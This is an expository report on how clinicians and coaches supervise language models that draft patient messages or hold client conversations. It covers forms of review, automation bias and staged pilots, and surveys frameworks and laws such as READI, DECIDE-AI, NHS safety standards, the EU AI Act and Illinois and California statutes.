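# Human oversight and expert-led pilots for language models in health care and coaching: practices, frameworks and evidence on harm

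## How a supervised deployment works, and what would show that it reduces harm

Human oversight of a language model means that a qualified person can check, change or stop what the model produces. This is usually called *human in the loop*, but the term covers such different practices that it is little help in judging safety without knowing who reviews what, and when. In hospitals, clinics, mental health services and coaching, language models draft replies to patients, write up consultations, suggest diagnoses or hold conversations with clients. A system is *people-facing* if its output reaches a patient or client, either directly or after a professional has reviewed it. Organisations usually introduce such a system through a *pilot*, a deployment limited in users, tasks, sites or time that is meant to settle whether and how to go further.

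### Why the errors are hard to spot

A language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time. At each step it computes how likely each possible next fragment is, given the text so far, and the software picks one. *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) describes two phases of development. Pre-training fits the model to the statistical relationships between words in a vast body of text. Post-training then adjusts it using examples of helpful answers and judgements about which of two answers is better. Neither phase guarantees that a given sentence is true of a particular patient.

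A language model's output is fluent whether or not it is correct. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reports an evaluation of 1,469 responses from a model that advised primary care clinicians in Nairobi. Evaluators judged that 83% fully addressed the clinical problem, and they found invented or clinically inaccurate content in 3.4%. One response expanded "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for fair general condition, into female genital circumcision. Another flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal without allowing for the city's altitude of about 1,800 metres. A reader who doesn't already know the shorthand or the altitude has little basis for spotting these errors. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* concludes that people must already have the right answer to be reliably safe from the wrong one.

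Missing content is harder to notice than invented content, because there is no odd sentence to catch the reader's attention. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 clinician-annotated sentences from model-written clinical notes. They found a 1.47% rate of invented content and a 3.45% rate of omissions.

A model can also answer the same question differently on another run, or after a small change of wording, so a good answer in testing does not guarantee a good one later. Williams and colleagues argue that evidence from a single point in time is therefore not enough to assure safety.

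### One message, from the patient to the audit

Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied a supervised system at the University Medical Center Groningen, in the Netherlands, from March to June 2024. When a patient writes to the hospital online, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, classifies the message as general, results, medications or paperwork. Each category has its own prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software combines with the message and selected items from the patient's chart, such as allergies, medication and coming appointments. GPT-4 then writes a draft reply. (Newer models have since overtaken both.) The clinician sees the message and the draft, and starts either from the draft or from a blank reply. The software does not allow the clinician to send the draft without reviewing it first.

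In one exchange about a stool test after a norovirus infection, the draft explained that the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and advised waiting that long. This was a reasonable general answer, which the clinician tailored to the patient. The clinician's reply opened with some sympathy, noted that the sample was for calprotectin (a marker of gut inflammation), advised waiting four weeks and explained what would happen next if the result was high.

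The record system logged each step. When clinicians kept a good part of the draft, the median time from last opening the message to sending the reply was 153 seconds. That time included both typing and the clinician's review, which was the safeguard.

The last stage is later audit, where the records are less informative than they look. Groningen's researchers measured how many of the draft's words remained in the final message. That measure does not show whether a heavy edit removed a dangerous error or only a stiff tone, or whether an unchanged draft was correct or had gone unread. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) criticises this reliance on edit counts and proposes classifying errors instead, with a language model doing the checking. Automated checking can screen far more messages than staff could read, but the checking model may fail in the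 same places as the model it checks, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*.

### Three forms of oversight

The Groningen arrangement is *review before sending*, in which a professional approves or edits each output before the patient or client sees it. This is the only form of supervision that can keep a wrong sentence from reaching the patient. It is limited by the reviewer's attention and knowledge, and it slows the reply. It suits letters and messages far better than live conversation, where a client would have to wait for approval after every line.

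Under *live supervision*, a professional watches the conversation as it happens and can interrupt it. The supervisor can apply a *stop criterion*, a condition fixed in advance for halting a conversation or a whole pilot, such as a client's mention of suicide. The supervisor can also pass the case from the model to a qualified person, which is called *escalation*. Interrupting an exchange that is going badly doesn't undo the messages the client has already received, and a supervisor with a dozen open conversations can't watch any of them properly.

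*Review afterwards* means that staff read some or all conversations after they end. The trial protocol *Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management* describes a chatbot for people who have had a procedure to open narrowed heart arteries. The system cannot yet raise real-time alerts or hand a case to the clinical team automatically. Staff read the logs daily and refer patients by hand when necessary, and the researchers tell patients at enrolment to seek emergency help for chest pain rather than rely on the chatbot. If a patient types about chest pain in the evening, their safety depends on that instruction until staff read the log.

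Reading afterwards has one advantage over the other two forms, which is that the reviewer can read the whole sequence of messages. This is necessary to catch the harms that Williams and colleagues describe as building up over weeks, such as growing dependency or the gradual reinforcement of distorted beliefs. Each message may look fine on its own, so a reviewer who approves messages one at a time could approve them all.

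### Automation bias

All three forms depend on a person noticing something, and the main threat is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, or the lack of one, despite available evidence to the contrary. Researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which the professional follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, from errors of omission, in which the professional fails to act because the system gave no prompt.

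A patient might ask for a repeat prescription and mention in passing that she has been dizzy. If the draft gives the wrong dose and the clinician sends it even though the right dose is open in the chart, that is an error of commission. If the draft deals with the prescription but ignores the dizziness, and the clinician does the same, that is an error of omission. Omissions seem more worrying for review before sending, because the reviewer's attention is on the text that is there. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* makes a related point about workload, which is that to catch an omission, a busy clinician has to go beyond answering the message and run through a checklist that nobody has asked for.

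*MDEF-AI*, a proposed evaluation framework, argues that clinicians take the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, and are more reassured the more they trust the system. If so, a good track record makes the remaining misses more dangerous. In experiments, wrong suggestions have had large effects on readers' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of clinical reasoning with AI, calls it plausible that fluent prose makes over-reliance worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

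### The usual order of introduction

Most published schemes start with expert testing, followed by silent mode, a small pilot, and wider release with monitoring, in roughly that order. *Clinical trials informed framework for real world clinical implementation and deployment* (Hernandez-Boussard, Landman and colleagues, 2025) bases its stages on drug development, with safety first, then efficacy, then comparison with an existing standard.

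In Groningen's expert testing, clinicians tried each version of each prompt on at least 20 past messages and commented on correctness, harmfulness and usefulness. They accepted the result after three to six rounds. Six other physicians then used the system for three months in a dummy copy of the record system.

*Silent mode* means running the model on real cases without showing its output to anyone who could act on it. The best argument for it comes from *The silent trial*, which reports on a model (not a language model) that predicted kidney obstruction in infants. Its developers had measured an AUC of 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, but on live cases the AUC was 0.50. The mix of patients' ages and affected kidney sides had changed, as had the image format. After corrections, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91, and no clinician had seen the useless predictions.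 Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) notes that there is still no agreed way to run a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical scores, but far fewer checked the output against what was clinically true in that setting.

A silent trial cannot show whether reviewers will catch the model's errors, because nobody is looking at its output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, which reports an NHS team's use of a chest X-ray tool in silent mode, lists removing the risk of automation bias among the merits of this approach. That risk was absent only because nobody saw the output. Reviewers' ability to catch errors can first be tested in the pilot, when professionals have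 the drafts in front of them and are working under real time pressure.

Monitoring continues after wider release because patients, models and staff habits change. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, finds that existing frameworks do not specify which warning signs should trigger a formal re-evaluation.

### Error, near miss and harm

An *error* is output that is wrong or leaves out something it should contain. A *near miss* is an error that could have caused harm but didn't, because somebody caught it or it had no effect. *Harm* is actual physical or psychological damage to the patient or client, including damage from delay. A draft that doubles a dose is a near miss if the clinician corrects it, or if the clinician sends it and the pharmacist refuses to dispense the dose. If the patient takes the tablets and falls ill, that is harm.

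Studies mostly count errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot of an AI scribe (software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note) in July and August 2024. Physicians checked 356 of 7,545 notes and rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it might cause if nobody corrected it. These ratings are useful for deciding which errors to fix first, but they measure potential harm, so an error can score high even if no patient was harmed.

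Finding no harm does not show that a deployment is safe, because harm can go unnoticed if nobody follows up the patients. Even with perfect follow-up, a statistical rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true rate of harm at about three divided by the number of cases, so a thousand conversations without an injury are compatible with a true rate of about one injury in every 330.

### What the evidence has to show

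Testing whether an oversight practice reduces harm requires comparing harm from the same tool with and without the practice. Most studies instead compare care with the tool to care without it. Suppose ordinary care leads to 10 harms per 10,000 messages, the tool without review to 30, and the tool with review to 10. A trial comparing the reviewed tool with ordinary care would find no difference, although review had prevented 20 harms per 10,000 messages. If the tool instead led to 6 harms with or without review, the trial would find a benefit, and a hospital might well credit its reviewers even though review had prevented no harm.

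Even a randomised study may not show whether oversight reduces harm. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), Google's system g-AMIE interviewed simulated patients by text and left all individual medical advice to a physician, who had to authorise it afterwards. Two groups of human clinicians did the same under the same rules. The overseeing physicians strongly preferred g-AMIE's consultations. Since every group worked under the same oversight, the study compared how well they conducted interviews but did not test what the authorisation step added.

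Evidence that drafts are useful is also easily mistaken for evidence that they are safe. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues found that clinicians started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, and took this to imply safe use. The figure is evidence that clinicians found the drafts worth starting from, though in more than half of those replies they then discarded nearly all the text. The study measured adoption, editing and time, but not harm to patients. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) is more careful. Six clinicians rated drafts from systems built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro well above those from the record system's own tool, and the paper states that this does not establish clinical safety.

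The right comparison is rare partly because few ethics committees would let a hospital switch off review to test its effect. Researchers can instead compare stronger and weaker review, but serious harm is uncommon, so the study has to be large. If harm occurred once in 1,000 messages and better review halved it, a trial would need roughly 47,000 messages in each group to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* similarly argues that definitive answers about surgical injuries will probably require comparative studies across many centres, and that better technical performance cannot replace such studies.

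Five kinds of study supply most of the evidence, and they differ in what they can establish.

- In a *randomised trial* chance decides who gets which arrangement, so a difference in outcomes beyond what chance would produce can be put down to the arrangement. *A “Do No Harm” Novel Safety Checklist and Research Approach* (2023) cautions that such trials are often too short or too small to reveal long-term adverse effects.
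- A *cluster-randomised trial* assigns whole clinics or teams by lot. It fits oversight well, because staff can hardly review one patient's messages strictly and the next patient's loosely, but it needs more patients for the same precision.
- A *single-arm study* gives everyone the system and has no comparison group; it can show that a practice is workable and what kinds of error turn up, but not that harm fell.
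- A *simulation* uses actors or written cases, which lets researchers plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch, though what happens to real patients stays out of reach.
- A *case report* describes one event in detail. It can prove that a certain harm is possible and trace how it came about, and it gives no idea of how often it happens.

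## What published frameworks and laws ask organisations to do

Organisations have to decide who reviews a model's output, and when, long before anyone has compared arrangements to see which prevents harm. Many base these decisions on published frameworks, in which researchers, professional bodies, regulators or companies set out steps for introducing a system. Some frameworks assess the application, while others assess the hospital that installs it or the paper that researchers write about it, but hardly any assess how well the reviewer catches errors.

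### Stages of autonomy in psychotherapy

*Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare* (Stade, Stirman and colleagues, 2024) sorts uses of language models in therapy by how much of the work the model does, an idea taken from self-driving cars. At the *assistive* stage, the model handles small, concrete tasks, much as a lane-departure warning helps a driver. At the *collaborative* stage, it produces much of the content of therapy, and a therapist selects from it, edits it or steps in. At the *fully autonomous* stage, it assesses the patient, chooses a treatment and delivers it without direct oversight.

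The running example is cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, a highly structured treatment. An assistive model chats with the patient to collect last week's sleep diary. A collaborative model summarises the diary, explains why spending less time in bed might help and proposes a sleep schedule. The therapist checks and adapts all of this before discussing it with the patient. An autonomous model delivers the whole course of treatment.

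The paper labels the collaborative stage "human in the loop", which covers two different arrangements. One is review before sending, where the therapist edits the model's messages. The other is live supervision, where a chatbot talks to the patient semi-independently while a provider monitors the discussion and takes over if necessary. Describing a service as collaborative therefore doesn't establish whether a bad message can reach a patient.

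The assistive stage has a similar gap. The sleep-diary chatbot counts as low risk because its task is narrow, but it speaks directly to patients, and a patient who is asked how he slept may answer that he lay awake thinking about killing himself. Even a tool with a narrow task therefore needs a route for escalation.

Stade and colleagues describe problems at each stage. Supervising an assistive tool adds to the therapist's work. Drafts from a collaborative tool save little time if they need heavy correction, and busy therapists may stop checking them, especially if managers raise caseloads because they expect the AI to free up time. Any time saved would then come from skipping the review that was meant to make the tool safe. An autonomous system could miss a suicide risk. The researchers favour assistive and collaborative uses for the short and medium term, and leave open whether full automation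 is a suitable goal.

The paper proposes an order of evidence for moving between stages. Developers first show that the system does no harm, or very little harm that its benefits outweigh, as in the earliest drug trials. They then test whether it is feasible and acceptable, and compare it directly with standard treatment. The paper also grades errors, treating a missed mention of suicidality as unacceptable and a wrong name for a patient's partner as tolerable. The order is sensible, but the paper gives no numbers, so a clinic would still have to decide how many conversations without a missed warning are enough.

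### The READI criteria

Several of the same researchers turned this into criteria in *Readiness Evaluation for Artificial Intelligence-Mental Health Deployment and Implementation (READI)* (Stade, Eichstaedt and colleagues), which proposes six tests of whether a mental health application is ready for clinical use. An earlier policy brief, *Toward Responsible Development and Evaluation of LLMs in Psychotherapy* (Stade, Stirman and colleagues, 2024), defines each test and applies some of them to an imaginary chatbot for depression.

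- *Safety* means that the application prevents dangerous behaviour by the people who use it and does not itself show inflammatory or extreme traits. The imaginary chatbot passes because its monitoring detects suicidality, self-harm, abuse and violence.
- *Privacy and confidentiality* means that the application discloses no health information without the patient's authorisation and lets patients see their own information. The chatbot passes here too, since patients can use it without letting third parties see their data.
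- *Equity* covers bias in how the application communicates, engages and works, along with equal usability across demographic groups and cultural responsiveness. To show this, a developer has to report results group by group, which takes many more patients than an overall average.
- *Engagement* should be neither too low nor too high for the individual patient. Heavy daily use counts against the chatbot, which is the reverse of how a consumer app would read the same figure.
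- *Effectiveness* means that the application draws on clinical science, reduces symptoms and impairment, and improves wellbeing. The chatbot fails, because nobody has shown that it is better than no treatment.
- *Implementation* means that the application fits clinical practice and existing technology, and is worth what it costs.

The brief recommends applying the criteria before large-scale deployment and repeatedly afterwards. It also recommends that developers and clinicians systematically record adverse events, including cases where the model missed a high-risk situation.

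READI is useful for noticing what a vendor has left out, but much less useful for deciding whether the evidence is good enough. The example chatbot passes on safety because it has a monitoring system, although there is no figure for how many suicidal messages the system catches and no named person who answers alerts overnight. *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* similarly criticises READI for specifying no testing procedures or benchmarks. Golden and Aboujaoude (2026), in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, add that READI produces no score, so it cannot be used to compare two tools numerically.

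Another difficulty for oversight is that all six criteria describe the application. A clinic could meet them all without finding out whether its therapists read the drafts.

### Reporting on the first live use

DECIDE-AI, which Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, covers the next step, the small studies in which clinicians first use a system on real patients. It is a reporting guideline, a list of what researchers must put in a paper so that readers can judge the study. It has 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones.

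Several of them directly concern oversight. Researchers should state the version of the system, how they prepared its users, and how they defined and looked for errors. They should describe any changes they made to the system during the study, which is important for language models because a team may rewrite its prompts every few weeks. They should also report how often users agreed with the system. An agreement rate alone is as ambiguous as the edit counts from Groningen, but alongside a count of errors found independently, it starts to show whether reviewers are catching errors.

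The guideline doesn't set a standard that a system must meet, so a team could follow every item when reporting on a dangerous system. It covers systems that support a clinician's decisions, and it appeared some months before ChatGPT. It is therefore hard to apply to a chatbot that talks to patients on its own, because the "user" whose training and judgement the paper should describe is then the patient.

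### Hospital governance in the United States

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of American healthcare organisations, issued guidance for hospitals on responsible AI use with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a membership body of health systems, patient groups and companies. The law firm Duane Morris counts seven elements in the guidance in *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance on Provider Use* (2025). *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists governance structures, patient privacy, data security, quality monitoring and voluntary safety reporting among them. The guidance also covers risk and bias assessment and staff training.

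A hospital would start by forming a governance team. HAP's *5 Fast Facts* (2025), a briefing for hospitals, recommends that the team include people with expertise in AI technology. The team writes policies, has the tool validated locally and then monitors it. Of these steps, local validation has the best evidence behind it, given how badly the kidney model described earlier performed on its first live cases.

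Hospitals decide for themselves how strictly to follow the guidance. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues) describes it as non-binding, and CHAI (2025) invites organisations to interpret it flexibly. Voluntary safety reporting will also miss events, probably more in hospitals where staff are short of time.

In 2026 CHAI published detailed governance playbooks, and a week later the Joint Commission opened a certification for hospitals and health systems (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). Assessors look at whether a hospital has sound processes for governance, data, bias, monitoring and training. The certification does not evaluate individual AI products or particular uses of them, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. A certified hospital might therefore still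 be running a poor chatbot, and would have to rely on its own processes to find out.

CHAI's mental health work includes a *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* with sample metrics. For one of these, annotators score each response from 0 to 5 for the accuracy and depth of its coping technique and its clinical alignment. Developers and the organisations that install the tool can use the same score before and after release to compare prompts or to see whether an update, even an unannounced one, has made the answers worse. The score does not measure harm, since a technically accurate breathing exercise may be the wrong answer to someone in crisis. Other groups are writing tests of this kind, including Spring Health, whose VERA-MH scheme is described in TechTarget's *New framework aims to drive ethical AI use in mental health*.

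### Clinical safety rules in the NHS

In England, the standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to organisations that put it into use. Both cover health software in general and are older than today's language models. According to *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (Adesuyi, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the standards require structured identification of hazards, steps to reduce the risks, and a clinical safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, oversees the process.

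For a tool that drafts replies to patients, a team might write down the hazard "draft ignores a symptom the patient mentioned", rate how serious the result could be and how likely it is, add controls, and rate the risk again. The obvious control is for a clinician to review every draft. The second rating then depends on how many omissions clinicians catch, which the method doesn't supply. Suppose that 30 in every 1,000 drafts contain a serious omission. Three get through if reviewers catch nine in ten, and 20 get through if they catch one in three, but the hazard log would list the same control, "clinician reviews draft", in both cases.

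Adesuyi and colleagues at George Eliot Hospital in Nuneaton argue that such frameworks describe good governance clearly but are of limited help in deciding whether to go live. They wrote a checklist of 46 items in eight domains, drawing mainly on their hospital's experience with software that detects fractures and software that helps with reading prostate scans. The clinical lead for the service completes the checklist with colleagues from safety, nursing, IT and information governance. If they can't agree, they refer the question to the hospital's safety or digital governance group.

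The team then scored the two deployments as they stood at the start, giving one point for each item in place and half a point for each item partly in place. Both scored 6 out of 6 on information governance and ethics. On monitoring, evaluation and stop rules, the fracture tool scored 2 out of 5 and the prostate tool 1 out of 5. On workforce readiness, which includes preparing staff for automation bias, the fracture tool scored 3 out of 5 and the prostate tool 2 out of 5. The hospital built its monitoring after problems appeared, and it was unclear what should happen when a clinician and the software disagreed.

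These figures are rough because staff who knew the deployments did the scoring and nobody checked whether independent raters would agree. Both tools analyse images, but the pattern is believable for language models too, perhaps because privacy paperwork has a legal deadline and a person responsible for it, while a stop criterion usually has neither.

### Standards for AI coaching

Coaching has no statutory regulator in most countries, so professional bodies set more of the standards. The main document is the International Coaching Federation (ICF)'s *Artificial Intelligence Coaching Framework and Standards* (2024). The ICF's summary, *ICF Artificial Intelligence (AI) Coaching Framework and Standards*, lists six domains: foundational ethics, co-creating the relationship, effective communication, facilitating learning and growth, assurance and testing, and technical factors such as privacy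 and accessibility.

The first four follow the headings of the federation's competencies for human coaches. This gives developers and buyers a shared description of a good coaching conversation, which general AI guidance lacks. It also carries over assumptions from human practice, such as that a coach who hears a client describe despair can stop coaching and refer the client to a therapist. The International Coaching Federation's *Coaching + AI* distinguishes coach-led, hybrid and AI-led coaching, and in the AI-led form there may be no coach to notice the despair. Coaches also do not need clinical training, so providers often have to find a qualified person outside the company to handle escalations, and they have to arrange this before clients start using the product.

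### A company's staged release

Jimini Health, a New York company that sells a mental health assistant called Sage to clinics, published its own safety framework in July 2025. The description below relies on the company's claims and on summaries of them.

Jimini Health's AI system, Sage, checks in with patients between therapy sessions. In its press release, Jimini Health (2025) recommends that clinicians steer and oversee the AI, that the system give explicit reasons for its actions, that new features go through staged testing, and that therapists define the priorities the model learns from. According to eMHIC's *Jimini Health advances AI safety framework for digital mental health*, each new feature first goes through red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. It then goes to a small supervised group of patients, and a clinical safety team reviews all the output.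 After wider release, AI judges help check the larger volume. The company also runs its own clinic, whose clinicians use every version before partner organisations do.

Throughout, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) scan what patients write for signs of suicidal thinking or psychosis. The framework warns against ending a conversation at the first sign of distress, because the patient may lose the only support available at that moment. Sage is supposed to ask a clarifying question first. This conflicts with the simplest stop criterion, which halts the conversation as soon as certain words appear. A cautious provider could alert a clinician and let the conversation continue, provided that a clinician is there to respond.

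Oversight seems to decrease as the product reaches more people, as it does in most staged schemes. During the small release, the safety team reviews everything. In a funding announcement, Jimini Health (2026) promises that every interaction is "visible to the supervising clinician", but with hundreds of patients checking in between sessions, most conversations would probably go unread. The company has not tied its stages to published results, and in 2025 it was still setting up clinical trials with American universities. The framework is also not independent of the academic work described above, since Jimini's chief scientist, Johannes Eichstaedt, co-wrote both the three-stage paper and READI.

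### The frameworks side by side

| Framework | Who reviews | What must be shown before expansion | What is monitored | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages and READI (Stade and colleagues) | The therapist, at the assistive and collaborative stages | Safety first, then feasibility, acceptability and benefit against standard treatment | Adverse events, including missed high-risk situations | The therapist, within a conversation |
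| DECIDE-AI | Whoever the study appoints; the paper must describe them | Nothing fixed; it governs reporting | Errors, harms, changes to the system, users' agreement with it | Left to the study's protocol |
| Joint Commission and CHAI | A governance team, at the level of the organisation | Local validation | Quality, bias and voluntarily reported safety events | The hospital, under its own policy |
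| NHS standards | A clinical safety officer reviews the hazards | A safety case with acceptable remaining risk | Hazards and incidents in use | The organisation using the software |
| International Coaching Federation | Depends on whether coaching is coach-led, hybrid or AI-led | Assurance and testing | No separate domain | No separate domain |
| Jimini Health (vendor) | A safety team at first, then the supervising clinician | Red-teaming and a clinician-reviewed pilot | High-risk cues, through classifiers | Clinicians "in control"; the announcements give no stop criterion |

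The last column is the vaguest. It is easy to write that a clinician can take over a conversation, but switching off a tool that a whole department relies on requires someone with the authority to do it and an agreed reason.

### Three laws that turn on human review

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a stop button or similar control. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

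Article 14 does not require a clinician to approve each message. Either live supervision or review before sending could satisfy it, but reading the logs the next morning would be hard to reconcile with the power to intervene. The Act also sets no performance standard for overseers. A hospital could train its staff about automation bias and record their attendance without knowing whether they accept wrong drafts less often.

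Golden and Aboujaoude note that the Act treats AI systems that qualify as medical devices as high risk. This applies only to devices that an outside body must assess before sale, and a coaching or wellness app will often fall outside the category. The duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law came into force on 27 July and moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices.

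Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy in the state. They may use AI for administration and for supporting work such as preparing notes, if they take full responsibility for the output. They need the client's written consent if a session is recorded or transcribed for this purpose. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect clients' emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan or a recommendation only if the professional reviews and approves it. Fines run up to $10,000 per violation.

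Illinois permits AI-generated treatment plans if they are reviewed before being sent, but it prohibits therapy chatbots even under live supervision. The second version of Stade and colleagues' collaborative stage, in which a chatbot runs the session while a provider watches, would be unlawful there. The makers of products like Sage have to determine whether check-ins between sessions count as therapeutic communication. The law does not cover the general-purpose chatbots that people already use for support, as long as nobody offers them as therapy, and a client turned away from a supervised tool may go to an unsupervised one. Golden and Aboujaoude list Nevada as having a similar prohibition, with Rhode Island and Maine following in 2026. Utah chose disclosure and privacy rules instead of a ban.

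*California's AB 3030*, in force since 1 January 2025, applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about clinical matters. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The notice must appear at the top of a written message and stay on screen throughout an online chat. Appointment reminders and bills are exempt, as is any message that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed.

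The exemption gives hospitals a reason to keep a clinician in the process, since many would rather not put an AI label on their letters. It also lets review replace disclosure, though the two are only partly substitutes. A patient who knows that a machine wrote the draft may question a strange dose, but she is more likely to trust the same text under her doctor's name. If the doctor only skimmed it, she has neither disclosure nor careful review to protect her. The statute doesn't define how carefully a provider must read, and a Californian hospital relying on the exemption could find, as at Groningen, that its records don't show whether anyone read an unchanged draft.

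### What the frameworks rest on

Most of these documents rest on expert judgement, gathered with varying formality. The three stages come from an analogy and the experience of a group of psychologists and computer scientists. According to its abstract, *Readiness Evaluation for AI-Mental Health Deployment and Implementation (READI)* bases its framework on a narrative review of existing frameworks, meaning a survey of the literature without a fixed protocol for what to include. CHAI's *Methodology for T&E Framework Development* describes a structured narrative review, which CHAI chose because the applications and studies varied too much for a stricter method. The coaching standard came from joint work by coaches and developers of AI coaching.

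DECIDE-AI has the most formal process behind it. Its organisers used a Delphi method, in which experts rate proposed items over several rounds and see a summary of one another's answers between rounds. The first round had 123 participants and the second had 138. This is good evidence of agreement about what a paper should report, but a Delphi process can't establish whether following the list makes patients safer. The George Eliot checklist has less formal agreement behind it but is based more on actual events, as its items record things that went wrong in one hospital.

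Some frameworks have been partly tested or validated, in each case by the team that wrote them. Golden and Aboujaoude compared seven academic schemes for mental health tools, including READI and one of their own, and found no validation study for READI. In a test of MHealth-EVAL, people role-played conversations with the team's own chatbot and judged its answers. The team reported good agreement between judges, with a kappa of 0.8 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance; 1 is perfect), but the judges included people who had generated the conversations. Another team showed that the items in its 27-item questionnaire, which 16 experts had helped to write, are statistically consistent with one another.

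They also found that none of the seven reported writing its criteria together with people who have lived with mental illness (*co-design*), and that none specified systematic surveillance for adverse events after release. The first gap may well contribute to the second, because patients would know which harms are missing from a clinic's incident log, such as a reply that left someone too ashamed to write again.

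Agreement between judges and consistency between a questionnaire's items suggest that a scheme measures something reliably, but they don't show that using it protects patients. Nobody appears to have tested any of these frameworks as a whole by comparing harm in organisations that follow it with harm in similar organisations that don't. More than 22,000 organisations are potential candidates for the Joint Commission's certification, but simply comparing those that get certified with those that don't would be misleading. The hospitals that volunteer are likely to be better run, which would make certification look more effective than it is. They will also have set up better reporting and so would record more incidents, which would bias the comparison in the other direction. A fair test would have to randomly assign when each organisation starts and send outside reviewers to look for harm in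 the same way everywhere.

### Acting before the trials exist

There is a good case for using the frameworks before trials are complete. In a nationally representative survey from late 2025 that Golden and Aboujaoude cite, 19.2% of American adolescents and young adults had used chatbots for mental health advice, mostly without telling anyone. Clinics that wait for those trials before acting leave this use unsupervised. Companies also update the models behind their products, often without notice, so a trial result from last year may describe a system that no longer exists. A rule that somebody must answer suicide alerts within a set time still applies when the model changes.

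Several of the recommendations hardly need a trial to justify them. Recording the model's version, naming the person who can switch it off and keeping a log of adverse events take little effort, and later researchers would have nothing to analyse without these records. At George Eliot, writing down stop rules before go-live would have taken a meeting or two. The case for acting without a trial is weaker for measures that take much more work, above all having clinicians review every message. Review takes time from other care, so it is more urgent to find out how much harm it prevents.

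An untested checklist can make an organisation feel safer without making it safer. George Eliot's scores for its fracture tool add up to 35 out of 46, or 76%, which would look respectable to a board, but the tool went live without most of its monitoring and stop rules. Adesuyi and colleagues rightly refuse to treat their percentages as thresholds for going live, but others may be less careful. A patient who sees an AI certificate in a hospital lobby is unlikely to realise that it covers no particular product. Golden and Aboujaoude mention a company that markets its therapy AI as "clinical-grade", a term with no agreed definition or external standard.

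Yang and Ha (2026) propose safeguards for AI in counselling but state that their framework doesn't itself establish clinical safety. They say it still needs simulation, usability testing with clinicians, feedback from clients and independent validation before routine use. This warning helps only if the people who approve the tool read it, and people often share checklists without their caveats.

On balance, the objection seems to apply more to how organisations use the frameworks than to having them, and part of the remedy is to measure how well clinicians catch errors instead of assuming that they do. Before going live, a hospital could place drafts with known errors in a dummy copy of its record system, count how many its clinicians catch on an ordinary working day, and put that figure in the safety case. It could repeat the test after each change of model and hold back wider release if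 the figure fell below the level assumed in the safety case.

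## Testing by clinicians and coaches before release

A safety case needs to include both how many bad drafts the model produces and what share of them reviewers catch. Clinicians and coaches can estimate the first figure before any patient or client uses the system by testing it on invented or reconstructed cases. Such tests have become large and fairly rigorous, and they have found serious faults in well-known models, but they provide much weaker evidence that a system will be safe in use.

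### What the experts do

Clinicians or coaches start by writing test cases. A good case resembles a real message, with irrelevant details, missing facts and perhaps a worrying symptom the patient mentions in passing. The experts also write a rubric, a scoring guide that lists what a good reply must include and avoid. If they write it before reading any of the model's answers, a fluent answer can't lower their standard. They then grade the replies, preferably without knowing which model wrote them.

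Testing a chatbot requires whole conversations with a simulated client, because a real client may hint at suicide only in the tenth message. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, argue that human role-play is expensive, raises ethical questions and can't keep up with new models, so they use a second language model to play the client.

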